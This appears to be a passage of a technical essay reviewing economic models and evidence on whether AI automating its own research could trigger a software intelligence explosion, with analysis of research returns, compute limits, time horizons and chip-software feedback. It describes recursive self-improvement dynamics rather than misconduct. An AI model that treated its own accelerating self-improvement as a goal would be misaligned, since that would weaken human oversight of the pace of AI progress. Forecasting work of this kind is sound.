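Only one interval lies entirely above 1, and it depends on paper counts. Chess has the best output data and gives the lowest central estimate among those based on a single field, though chess programs may be a poor guide to research on language models. The rows are also not fully independent. For example, Tadepalli's headcount figure uses the same OpenAI staff numbers that Ho and Whitfill used.

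Apart from Davidson and Houlden's, the estimates do not allow for fixed compute. Ho and Whitfill note that if σ = 1 and the compute share is two thirds, their estimates should be divided by three to apply to a laboratory with fixed chips, which puts all the central values below 1. The figure for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, with an interval from 0.36 to 1.07. They present this as a baseline because the true value of σ is unknown.

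Most of these estimates also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. They track the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability, but the number of AI researchers that a fixed set of chips can support depends on the compute needed to run each researcher. Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows whether the two kinds of efficiency have similar returns to research.

Tadepalli tries to correct this by giving half the weight to the cost of running models. Among models that anyone can download, the price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell 3.2-fold a year after adjusting for better hardware, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. Unadjusted prices have fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Dividing those rates by headcount growth would put r between 2.6 and 7.9, but they also reflect better chips and companies' pricing decisions.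 Developers can also make a model cheaper to run by spending more compute on training it, which a laboratory with no compute to spare would find harder.

### Progress that depends on larger training runs

Researchers usually infer algorithmic progress by measuring how much AI capabilities have improved, subtracting the improvement that larger training runs alone would have produced, and attributing the rest to better algorithms. Economists measure technological progress in much the same way, as the growth in output that capital and labour do not explain. Applied to AI, the method assumes that a better algorithm multiplies the value of compute by the same factor in small and large training runs.

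Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). According to Tadepalli, they retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the differences to the largest training runs. Their experiments account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations that help more at larger scales contributed a factor of 2,700. The rest contributed a factor of only 2.6, or about 9% a year, while total efficiency rose about 2.2-fold a year.

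Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains in big training runs and relatively small ones in small runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach's group for a smaller difference, with progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest. The small-scale rate is probably higher than 9% because small runs still benefit partly from innovations that favour large ones.

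This matters for a laboratory with fixed chips because its training runs would stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with a deliberately extreme equation,

C = min(A, T) · T,

in which C stands for capabilities rather than compute, and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capabilities only as long as A is below T. Once A exceeds T, capabilities stay at T² until training compute grows.

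Suppose A and T are both 100, so C is 10,000. Researchers then improve the algorithms a hundredfold, raising A to 10,000, while training compute, T, stays at 100. C does not change. Later the company buys ten times as much compute, and C rises to 1,000,000. An analyst who calculated software efficiency in the usual way, as C divided by T, would find no progress when the algorithms improved and a tenfold gain when the company added compute.

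In such a world, measured software efficiency would follow the growth of compute as long as A stayed above T. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If it grew 4.5-fold a year, an analyst who measured effort by headcount would estimate r at 1.75, even though better software would add nothing to capabilities on fixed chips.

Nobody proposes this equation as a realistic description, and Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation of the evidence. Developers may have found algorithms that favour large training runs because they expected their own runs to keep growing, and so had little reason to look for methods that would help only at a fixed scale. If they faced a lasting shortage of compute, they might shift their research towards getting more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call such a shift directed technical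 change. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could make the same shift.

Both explanations fit the historical pattern. The training needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, which gives some support to the second. GPT-2's performance is a fixed target and very modest by today's standards, so the fall shows that small-scale training can improve about 2.5-fold a year. But even those improvements came from a research community whose total compute was growing rapidly.

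The choice has a large effect on r. Tadepalli averages four estimates of efficiency growth, with a weight of one sixth on the scale-independent rate of 9% a year, and gets an r of 1.07. It would be 1.26 without that rate and 0.10 with that rate alone. The value of 1.26 is appropriate if a laboratory with fixed chips could keep finding improvements suited to its scale. If it could not, a value close to 0.10 is appropriate.

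### How close the present loop is to the threshold

The condition r > 1 applies once AI has taken over research completely, so that research effort grows in step with software efficiency. At present AI does only part of the work, and effort responds less. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split the loop into three links and multiply them. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

r × e₁ × e₂ > 1,

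where e₁ is the percentage rise in research effort when AI capabilities rise by 1%, and e₂ is the percentage rise in capabilities when software efficiency rises by 1%.

They measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index and define a 1% rise in capabilities as a rise of 0.01 points, which makes e₂ about 6.5. Each further point on the index requires software efficiency to grow by 1/6.5, or 0.154 log points. They set r to 1, so research effort must grow by the same amount to keep software improving at a constant percentage rate. A model one point better must therefore raise research effort by about 15% to maintain that rate. If it raises effort by more, progress accelerates even without growth in staff or compute.

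This figure depends on several assumptions.

| Assumption | Basis | Effect if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency triples every year, at a steady pace | The estimate for pretraining up to 2023 | Faster progress would lower the 15% |
| Research effort triples every year | Staff growth of two- to threefold and chip growth of 3.3-fold, with unknown spending shares | Slower growth of effort would lower it |
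| Compute for running AI researchers adds little to the growth of effort | No data on its share of spending | A larger contribution would raise it |
| People, AI researchers and experiment compute combine into one measure of effort | Lets data on human research stand in for AI research | Unclear |
| A gain in software efficiency raises capabilities as much as an equal gain in training compute | Conventional, but Gundlach and colleagues' results count against it | Weaker gains from software would raise it |
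| Each percentage gain in efficiency adds the same number of points, however capable AI becomes | A nearly straight line over a wide range of compute | A ceiling on capabilities would raise it |

The third assumption may already be out of date, because the share of OpenAI's research compute that goes to coding by AI rose 100-fold in six months. If running AI researchers took an average of only 5% of the research budget over those months, effort would have grown by about 1.5 log points a year instead of 1.1. For the same growth in efficiency, r would be 0.73 instead of 1, and the required response would be 21%.

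Cunningham and colleagues compare the threshold with experience since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool, Claude Code. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential study found that it made them less productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since estimated in a survey that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4/16, or about 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would have taken roughly a twelvefold gain.

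The 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely an exaggeration. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4- to twofold, which would be 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points. Staff time is also only one part of research effort. If it accounts for half, a fourfold gain in productivity raises effort by only 4% per point. The fourfold estimate also appeared in the documentation for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it may not correspond exactly to the 16 points.

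However, 9% could be too low an estimate of the current response. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is probably increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the response had risen in a straight line from zero over the 16 points and averaged 9%, it would have reached 17% by the end, which is above the threshold. If the gain was twofold instead of fourfold, the same calculation ends at 9%. The data are therefore compatible with a loop that was too weak on average over the period, but they don't establish how strong it is today.

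The threshold is as uncertain as r, because it equals 15% divided by r. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of r for language models, 1.89, would lower it to 8%, just below the estimated 9%. The chess estimate would raise it to 19%, and the 0.53 from the earlier example with fixed compute would raise it to 29%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback is probably not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but that their model does not rule one out in the near future. This is a fair reading, though the first conclusion depends on an r close to 1 as well as on the survey.

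They also suggest estimating the response without asking staff how productive they feel. Suppose the contribution of AI researchers depends on how many the company runs and how capable they are. Studies of the trade-off between training and running models suggest that one more point on the index is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more compute for running them. Multiplying this by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers gives the response of total effort. At the upper value, the company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold, and at the lower value even the entire budget would fall just short. The underlying studies are old and used different tasks, so these numbers are only a rough check, but they show why the missing spending figures matter.

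A response above the threshold might also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half the compute, making one process ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency by a factor of 1.8. Even if that process needed no compute at all, the factor would rise only to 2. Measurements taken early in this improvement could therefore show a strong loop shortly before it weakened.

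### What AI companies disclose

AI companies now publish many figures on how much of their research AI does, but none of them measures how much research effort rises when capabilities rise by one point and nothing else changes. That measurement is needed to compare the loop with the threshold.

Anthropic's measure of AI automation is perhaps the most systematic. As Tadepalli explains, the company divided its work on model research and development into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. It published only the totals. Chan and colleagues report a rise based on these ratings, from 1% of the work automated in March 2026 to 26% in August.

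Turning that into research effort takes further assumptions. Suppose AI has freed exactly this share of staff time, and staff have spread the time evenly over their remaining work. Their output would then have risen by a factor of 0.99/0.74, or 1.34, in five months. If staff time were the only input to research, this increase would exceed the threshold as long as Anthropic's models gained less than about 1.9 points on the index over those months. If staff time accounted for half of research effort, the limit would be about one point. But staff may have delegated more because they had better tools or were more used to working with AI, neither of which requires a more capable model. The freed time may also have been worth little if AI took over the easiest work.

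Other disclosures measure how much code engineers write. Anthropic has reported that the number of lines each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Writing code is only one part of research, so more code does not necessarily lead to more discoveries. For example, an engineer might now write eight versions of an experiment but have enough chips to run only one.

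The 100-fold increase in the share of OpenAI's research compute used for AI coding has a different limitation. It shows that the company found AI coding worth much more of its compute, but the figure doesn't include the starting or current share. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%. A rise from 0.01% to 1% would hardly affect total research effort, whereas a rise from 0.5% to 50% would change it a great deal. OpenAI and Google have also said that their staff use AI in nearly all technical work, but that doesn't measure how much it speeds them up.

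Tests of successive models on the same task come closer, because they at least relate performance to improvements in the models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test that compared AI and human researchers' decisions about what to do in a research project. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Converting a win rate into research effort would require knowing how much a better decision is worth. On benchmarks of AI research, recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they rarely solve complex debugging problems. No common scale exists for combining such results.

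These changes also make r harder to estimate. Dividing software growth by headcount growth gave a reasonable estimate of r while people did nearly all the research. If AI has made staff several times as productive since early 2025, research effort has grown much faster than headcount, and new estimates that count only people will overstate r.

A randomised trial could measure the missing response more directly, and Cunningham and colleagues list one among the data they would most like to have. A company could give some researchers its newest model and others the previous one, keep their compute budgets equal, and compare how much each group achieves. If the models were two points apart, the group with the newer model would have to achieve about a third more than the other to reach the threshold, and more than that if staff time is only part of research effort.

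## Leaving out population and the human workforce

As long as AI does only part of the research, progress also depends on how many people do the rest. Closed models hold that number fixed or leave people out. In Jones's theory, growth fades if the number of researchers stays constant. Over most of human history, though, population changed as part of a feedback loop much like the one AI researchers now model.

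### More people, more ideas, more people

At the growth rate of a million years ago, the human population would have taken about 230,000 years to double. At the rate of the 1960s it took 35. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained this acceleration with two assumptions. The first comes from Malthus. Because land is fixed, each extra worker adds less output than the last, so better technology leads to more people instead of richer ones. The second is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Since everyone can use an invention, technology then improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people. Together the assumptions imply that the growth rate of the population p is proportional to p itself:

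(dp/dt)/p = b·p, where b is a constant.

Kremer tested this on 37 population estimates reaching back a million years. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more annual population growth, and population size accounted for 92% of the variation in the growth rate. The oldest estimates rest on archaeology, and *Explosive growth from AI automation* acknowledges reasonable debate about how reliable such data are. But Kremer got almost the same coefficient using only data from after 200 BC. He also found that among societies isolated from one another, those that started with more people had faster technological change.

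Growth of this kind is singular, meaning that it reaches infinity in a finite time. If we start from the three billion people alive in 1960 and use Kremer's coefficient, the population becomes infinite in about 2023. Three electrical engineers, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, had fitted a similar curve in 1960 and concluded, presumably in jest, that this would happen on Friday, 13 November 2026.

Kremer's loop could accelerate even if ideas fairly quickly became harder to find. If landowners receive a third of output, which Kremer calls a generous estimate, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people. The loop then accelerates in Jones's equation whenever r is above one third. *Explosive growth from AI automation* cites an estimate of r for the modern American economy of 0.32, just below that threshold, and a smaller share for land would lower the threshold.

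The loop broke at the link from technology to population. Technology eventually improved faster than the population could grow, so income per head rose, and at higher incomes families had fewer children. Kremer cites research that attributes this partly to higher wages, which mean parents give up more pay for the time they spend raising children, and partly to longer education. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s. Once better technology no longer raises the population growth rate n, Jones's formula g = rn applies, and the growth of ideas depends on n.

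Automated research restores the link between better technology and more researchers, because doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Tadepalli describes efficiency improvements as "population growth for AI labor." In one respect, this loop is weaker than Kremer's, because doubling efficiency supports only twice as many AI researchers, while doubling technology could eventually support eight times as many people. That is why the threshold for r is 1 instead of one third. But the AI loop is far faster, since efficiency has recently tripled in a year. A developer that grows richer also has no reason to run fewer copies.

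Closed models can safely ignore births over the periods they usually forecast, because a child born in 2026 will not start work in a laboratory before the late 2040s. Leaving out hiring is riskier, because headcount at the leading AI companies has grown 2.4-fold a year. This rate cannot last, since a workforce of 10,000 growing that fast would exceed the world's population within 16 years.

### When AI does part of the research

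Suppose AI contributes a share f of research, in the sense that 1% more AI labour raises research effort by f% and 1% more human labour raises it by (1−f)%. Compute is fixed, so AI labour grows at the same rate g as software efficiency. Human researchers grow at rate n. Research effort then grows at

g_R = f·g + (1−f)·n.

On a balanced growth path, software efficiency grows r times as fast as research effort, so g = r·g_R. Substituting and solving for g gives

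g = (1−f)·r·n / (1 − f·r).

| Share of research done by AI | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2n | n | 0.8n |
| 25% | 1.29n | n | 0.75n |
| 50% | 1.5n | n | 0.67n |
| 75% | 3n | n | 0.5n |
| 80% | 6n | n | 0.44n |
| 100% | explosion | constant growth, whatever n is | growth fades to zero |

With r = 1.2, the explosion begins once f passes 1/r, or about 0.83. Below that, the human workforce still determines long-run growth, and automation multiplies its effect, though only slightly at first. Anthropic reports having automated about a quarter of its research, which would raise long-run growth only from 1.2n to 1.29n. Most of the increase comes between 75% and 83%, so a company could automate three quarters of its research and still see little sign in its growth rate that automating another tenth would start the explosion.

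With r = 0.8, more automation slows long-run growth because software efficiency grows more slowly than the human workforce. Automation therefore replaces a faster-growing group of researchers with a slower-growing one. This result assumes that people never take back a task from AI. If they can, they will return to the automated tasks once there are enough people, and long-run growth goes back to 0.8n.

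The formula describes long-run growth and leaves out the one-off jump from automation. Suppose AI takes over half of research and supplies 100 times as much labour there as people did. Research effort immediately rises tenfold, and with λ = 0.6 the pace of progress roughly quadruples. If r is 0.8 and the human workforce keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, the pace takes a little over a year to fall by half. Efficiency therefore stays higher for many years than it would have been without automation, but eventually ends up lower because its long-run growth rate is lower.

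The explosion at 83% depends on how well research tasks can replace one another. The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between the work AI does and the work people do. If the elasticity is lower, the tasks left to people eventually limit the pace of research, and long-run growth for r = 1.2 returns to 1.2n for any fixed f below 100%. An explosion then requires the automated share to keep rising.

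### Tasks that only people can do

Tadepalli builds his model around that rising share. He objects that in Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. He points out that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he divides research into many tasks, some of which AI cannot do no matter how many copies a company runs.

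The model has a fixed number of people, L, and a fixed stock of chips that can run the equivalent of X AI researchers. People can do every research task, but AI can do only some. Each 1% rise in the level of AI technology, A, increases X by η% (efficiency) and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ% (capability). The tasks are complements, so the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is below 1. This is different from the elasticity between labour and experiments discussed earlier.

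The table shows the research effort of a laboratory with 1,000 people and chips that can run 9,000 AI researchers, with σ set to 0.61, Tadepalli's central value. It gives this effort as the number of people needed to achieve the same without AI.

| AI researchers | AI can do half of the tasks | AI can do 90% of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 4,200 | 10,000 |
| 90,000 | 5,400 | 64,000 |
| Unlimited | 5,900 | 370,000 |

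If only efficiency improves, the laboratory moves down the first column, and further improvements soon add almost nothing to its effort because its people cannot keep up with their half of the work. Economists call this a Baumol effect. In general, if q is the share of tasks that only people can do, effort cannot exceed L·q^(−1/(1−σ)).

If only capability improves, the laboratory moves along the first row. The same number of AI researchers spread over more tasks, which leaves fewer tasks for the people but adds no workers. Effort cannot exceed L + X, which is 10,000 here, and the laboratory reaches that limit when AI can do 90% of the tasks. After that, its research workforce is constant while ideas keep getting harder to find, so its growth slows as it would in Jones's economy with a constant population.

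A software intelligence explosion requires both limits to rise faster than ideas get harder to find:

efficiency returns = λη/β > 1,

capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1.

The first is r, as before, with efficiency measured by the number of AI researchers the chips can run. In the long run, the lower of the two determines whether progress accelerates, so an excess in one cannot make up for a shortfall in the other. Progress can accelerate in this model even if the human workforce stays constant and research is never fully automated, provided that the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks fast enough.

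### From time horizons to automated research

Tadepalli uses the value of r from the previous section, 1.07, for the efficiency returns. Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do, so he uses METR's time horizon instead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced this measure and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

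Tadepalli starts from the faster trend since 2023, in which the horizon doubles every 131 days, or grows by 1.93 log points a year. He attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to larger training runs, which a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips could not carry out. He then assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. Finally, he assumes that the lengths of long research tasks follow a Pareto distribution, so the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). With his estimate of k = 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work.

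Dividing by the growth of headcount, 0.86 log points a year, and allowing for σ gives capability returns of

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86),

or 3.45 before rounding the inputs. To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times.

| | Central estimate | Median of draws | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
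| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

The median for capability is well below the central estimate because the ranges for k and σ extend further down than up. Both conditions hold in 49% of draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. He says it is not the probability of an explosion, and he considers the data too noisy for a precise probability even if the model is right.

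Tadepalli is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, because its returns are the lower of the two in 80% of draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produce an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. At the central estimates, cutting the efficiency returns by about 6% would rule out an explosion, and he suggests that regulators who want to slow AI could concentrate on efficiency. But the 95% interval is so wide that a 6% cut might be unnecessary or far too small.

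In the 51% of draws without an explosion, growth with staff and chips held fixed does not keep accelerating and normally fades. The size of the human workforce then matters again, as it does in Jones's theory.

### The length of the longest tasks

The ranking of the two conditions depends on k, which Tadepalli estimated from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. His paper also reports k for lower cut-offs. The last column below gives the capability returns recalculated for each value of k, with the other inputs unchanged.

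| Tasks longer than | Number of tasks | k | Capability returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 27 | 0.52 | 1.4 |
| 2 hours | 19 | 0.73 | 1.9 |
| 4 hours | 15 | 1.31 | 3.45 |

k more than doubles across the rows, whereas it would stay about the same if task lengths followed a Pareto distribution from one hour upwards. The two obvious explanations have opposite implications. Long tasks may really be rarer than a Pareto distribution implies, and automation would then complete the remaining work even faster than Tadepalli assumes. Or the sample may lack long tasks because they are hard to measure. METR's suite has 31 tasks with estimated lengths of eight hours or more, but people have completed only five of them under timed conditions, and Tadepalli leaves out the rest. The longest measured task took 18.5 hours. A one-month research project takes roughly nine times as long, so the model uses a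 pattern seen between 4 and 18.5 hours to describe most of the work that matters later.

The capability condition still holds when only k is set to its lowest value. It also holds when only σ is set to 0, meaning that no task can replace another, with returns of about 1.35. But when both changes are made together, returns fall to about 0.5. Tadepalli takes his central σ from a model of the whole economy and says that nobody has estimated it for AI research.

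Anthropic's figures from the previous section allow a rough check that doesn't rely on task lengths. The share of work that AI had not automated fell from 99% to 74% in five months, a decline of 0.70 log points a year, whereas Tadepalli's inputs imply 2.5. Putting the slower rate into his formula gives capability returns of about 0.95, just below the threshold of 1. However, five months is a short period, and Anthropic counts work as automated only if AI does it with no more than high-level supervision, which is a stricter test than a 50% success rate. The Pareto assumption also applies only to the longer tasks, so the decline could speed up later. Still, the check suggests that the estimate of 3.45 is less safely above the threshold than it appears.

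Under the Pareto assumption, the share of research tasks that only humans can do also keeps shrinking towards zero. If that share stayed at 1% forever, the formal condition for an explosion would fail. But with σ = 0.61, research effort could still rise about 130,000-fold before those tasks stopped it, so the failure might not matter in practice for a long time.

### Whether longer tasks are harder

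Tadepalli's sharp boundary between tasks that AI can and cannot do is a simplification. Ord, whose work Tadepalli cites to support it, points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that AI fails at some tasks that people finish quickly, such as simple spatial reasoning problems, but quickly does others that would take people extremely long. The boundary also depends on the reliability required. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success but only 15 minutes at 80%. Tadepalli replies that the two horizons have grown at the same rate, and only the growth rate enters his formula.

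A more serious problem is that equal percentage gains in the horizon may not be equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI and compared this with how long the task takes people. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises at all. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

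GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so the trend that Tadepalli uses starts in the flat region below 30 minutes, where progress is easy. This probably accounts for some of the trend's speed. If the horizon doubled every 196 days, METR's figure for 2019 to 2025, the capability returns would be about 2.3, which is still above 1. Above 30 minutes, Nguyen and Fithian find a relationship regular enough to give time horizons some meaning. But 29% of the task times, including most of the longest, come from experts' judgements instead of timed attempts.

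AI research may also differ from METR's tests. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fits similar horizons to mathematical programming problems and treats them as summaries of one benchmark that depend on the kind of task and the human times used for comparison. METR's tasks are scored automatically, have a clear scope and involve little outside context. They average 3.2 on METR's 16-point messiness scale, and none scores above 8. If messiness shortened the horizon for research by the same factor at every task length, the growth rate would not change, and neither would Tadepalli's estimate. But a month-long project probably has vaguer goals and involves more outside context than a one-hour task, in which case the horizon for real research would grow more slowly than the one METR measures.

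The model may instead underestimate the effect of AI that surpasses people. Tadepalli treats a task as automated once AI can do it, so an AI system that chose research directions better than any human would count only as more efficient at that task. He acknowledges that this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement about what to study, which plays a large part in the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

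## Leaving out hardware and other fields of research

An AI system that can do software research can probably also do some computer chip design. Better chips run more AI researchers and more experiments, which speeds up software research. This is a technological feedback loop, in which progress in one field speeds up research in another, which speeds up the first. A closed model of software leaves this loop out, because in the model better software doesn't speed up chip progress.

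### Two fields that help each other

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend Jones's equation to a network of research fields. The simplest network has two. Let A be software efficiency, as before, and let Q be the quality of chips, meaning the computing power that a given amount of money buys. With k₁ and k₂ as constants,

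dA/dt = k₁ A^(1−β_A) Q^(φ_A),

dQ/dt = k₂ Q^(1−β_Q) A^(φ_Q).

Each β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find in its own field. The new parameters, φ_A and φ_Q, measure spillovers between fields. A 1% improvement in chips raises the rate of discovery in software research by φ_A%, and a 1% improvement in software raises the rate of discovery in chip research by φ_Q%.

To see when progress accelerates, divide each equation by its own technology to get the growth rates g_A and g_Q, then take logarithms and differentiate:

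d(ln g_A)/dt = φ_A g_Q − β_A g_A,

d(ln g_Q)/dt = φ_Q g_A − β_Q g_Q.

Software growth speeds up if chips improve more than β_A/φ_A times as fast as software. Chip growth speeds up if chips improve less than φ_Q/β_Q times as fast as software. Both can happen at once only if β_A/φ_A is smaller than φ_Q/β_Q, or in other words if

φ_A φ_Q > β_A β_Q.

When this inequality holds, the ratio of the two growth rates moves into the range where both rates rise, and A and Q go to infinity at the same finite date. When the inequality is reversed, both growth rates eventually fall.

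Suppose that β is 0.5 in software and 0.4 in hardware, and that both spillovers are 0.5. Software would grow only as the square of time if chips never improved, and chips would grow as time to the power 2.5 if software never improved, so neither field would explode alone. Together they explode, because the product of the spillovers (0.25) is greater than the product of the β values (0.20).

The same result follows from the matrix of exponents.

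| | Exponent on A | Exponent on Q |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chip research | 0.5 | 0.6 |

If you repeatedly multiply a pair of numbers by such a matrix, each multiplication eventually scales the pair by about the same factor, which is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Growth explodes if this eigenvalue is above 1. Here it is the larger solution of (0.5−μ)(0.6−μ) = 0.25, about 1.05. With only one field, the matrix is a single number, the exponent p from the closed model, and the condition is again p > 1.

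Davidson and colleagues warn that ignoring spillovers can make an explosive system look stable. In the example, someone who studied software with chips held fixed would find an exponent of 0.5, and someone who studied chips with software held fixed would find 0.6. Both measurements would be correct, and each field would slow down on its own.

A model of AI capability growth can leave out another field of research unless spillovers between that field and AI run in both directions. AI may transform cancer research, for instance, but if better cancer treatments don't speed up AI research, the product of the two spillovers is zero, and the model can leave medicine out. The spillover back to AI may be indirect. For example, better software could help materials science, which helps chipmaking, which helps software.

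### Why adding a loop cannot weaken the system

An earlier section relied on the claim that adding a helpful link to a network cannot weaken it. The matrix gives a short proof.

Each entry of the matrix's nth power is a sum over all n-step routes from one field to another, where each route contributes the product of the exponents along it. If no exponent is negative, increasing one cannot reduce any of these products, so no entry can fall. The largest eigenvalue is the rate at which the entries grow as n increases (the limit of the nth root of their sum), so it cannot fall either.

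If a new field is not connected to the others, the enlarged matrix has all the eigenvalues of the old one plus the new field's own exponent, 1−β, so its largest eigenvalue is at least as large as before. Connecting the field replaces zeros with positive spillovers, which by the first step cannot lower the largest eigenvalue. If β is above 1, the field's own exponent is negative and the argument about routes does not apply directly. Adding the same large constant to every diagonal entry solves this problem, because it raises every eigenvalue by that constant, which we can then subtract.

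A software-only model with an exponent above 1 therefore remains explosive however many helpful fields a modeller adds. The proof needs three assumptions, though.

Every spillover must be zero or positive. Competition for chips does not violate this condition if each field gets a fixed share of them. A chip that runs hardware research cannot run software research at the same time, but fixed shares change only k₁ and k₂, which slows both fields without altering the eigenvalue. If one field took a growing share as technology improved, the exponents themselves would change.

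The exponents already in the matrix must also stay the same when the new field is added, which is doubtful for AI. Existing estimates of the returns to software research may include some of the contribution of improving chips. Adding hardware to the model while keeping the old estimate would then count that contribution twice, and the correct software exponent might be low enough to bring the whole system below the threshold.

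Finally, the exponents must be constant. If chips and software complement each other closely, improving only one helps less and less, and the spillover fades. Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite such bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

### Where ideas get harder to find fastest

Chip research seems a promising field to add, because its difficulty parameter, β, is unusually low. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) compares fields by research productivity, defined as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. It calculates β by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of the technology, which amounts to setting λ to 1. The ranges in the table come from different measures of research effort or output.

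| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| American listed companies | Three decades | −14.5% to −4.5% | 0.9 to 1.8 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% to +1.3% | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −6.1% to −3.3% | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −7.3% to −4.4% | 3.8 to 6.3 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9% to −6.2% | 4.5 to 7.2 |
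| The American economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |

People often cite chips as the best example of ideas getting harder to find. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) report that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Yet the table gives chips the lowest β of any field apart from one measure of cotton. Research productivity fell by about 7% a year while chip density grew by 35% a year, so β is about 0.2 (7/35), meaning that each percentage point of progress made the next only slightly harder. Productivity fell quickly because the industry kept hiring researchers, and Bloom and colleagues attribute that hiring to the enormous demand for better chips.

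The values of β are not directly comparable across fields because they depend on the units of measurement. Corn yields double much less often than chip density does. Measuring chips by the square of their density would halve β to 0.1 without any change in the research. The condition for two fields avoids this problem because squaring Q halves both β_Q and φ_A, the effect of chips on software research, so both sides of the inequality fall by half. Determining which side of the threshold the pair is on therefore requires measuring both β for chips and the spillovers, using the same units.

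### Whether AI improves chip design

It is fairly easy to believe that progress in chips helps progress in software, but the evidence that AI helps progress in chips has been harder to interpret.

The best-known case is AlphaChip, a Google system that decides where to place the large blocks of a chip, such as its memory. Its developers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that it produced layouts at least as good as those of human experts in under six hours. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that Google used 10, 15 and then 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive generations of its AI chips. If these layouts were better than what people would have drawn, the loop already exists, since Google uses these chips for its AI work.

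Researchers dispute whether AlphaChip's layouts were better. In 2023, a group of chip-design researchers could not reproduce the advantage. Goldie and colleagues objected that the group had skipped the pre-training that lets AlphaChip learn from earlier designs, used a twentieth as many processes to collect its experience, stopped training too early, and tested it on outdated chip technology. They also pointed out that *Nature* had investigated the complaints and upheld the paper.

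The group then repeated the work with these objections in mind in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, with text updated to November 2025). They started from the pre-trained model that Google had released, used about ten times as many processes to collect training data as before, trained for twice as long as suggested, and added designs in modern 7-nanometre technology. Human experts still did better than Google's method, and so did simulated annealing, a decades-old search method that tries random changes and gradually stops accepting bad ones. Pre-training did help on one large design, where training from scratch had failed. Cheng and colleagues know of no published case of outsiders reproducing the original claims.

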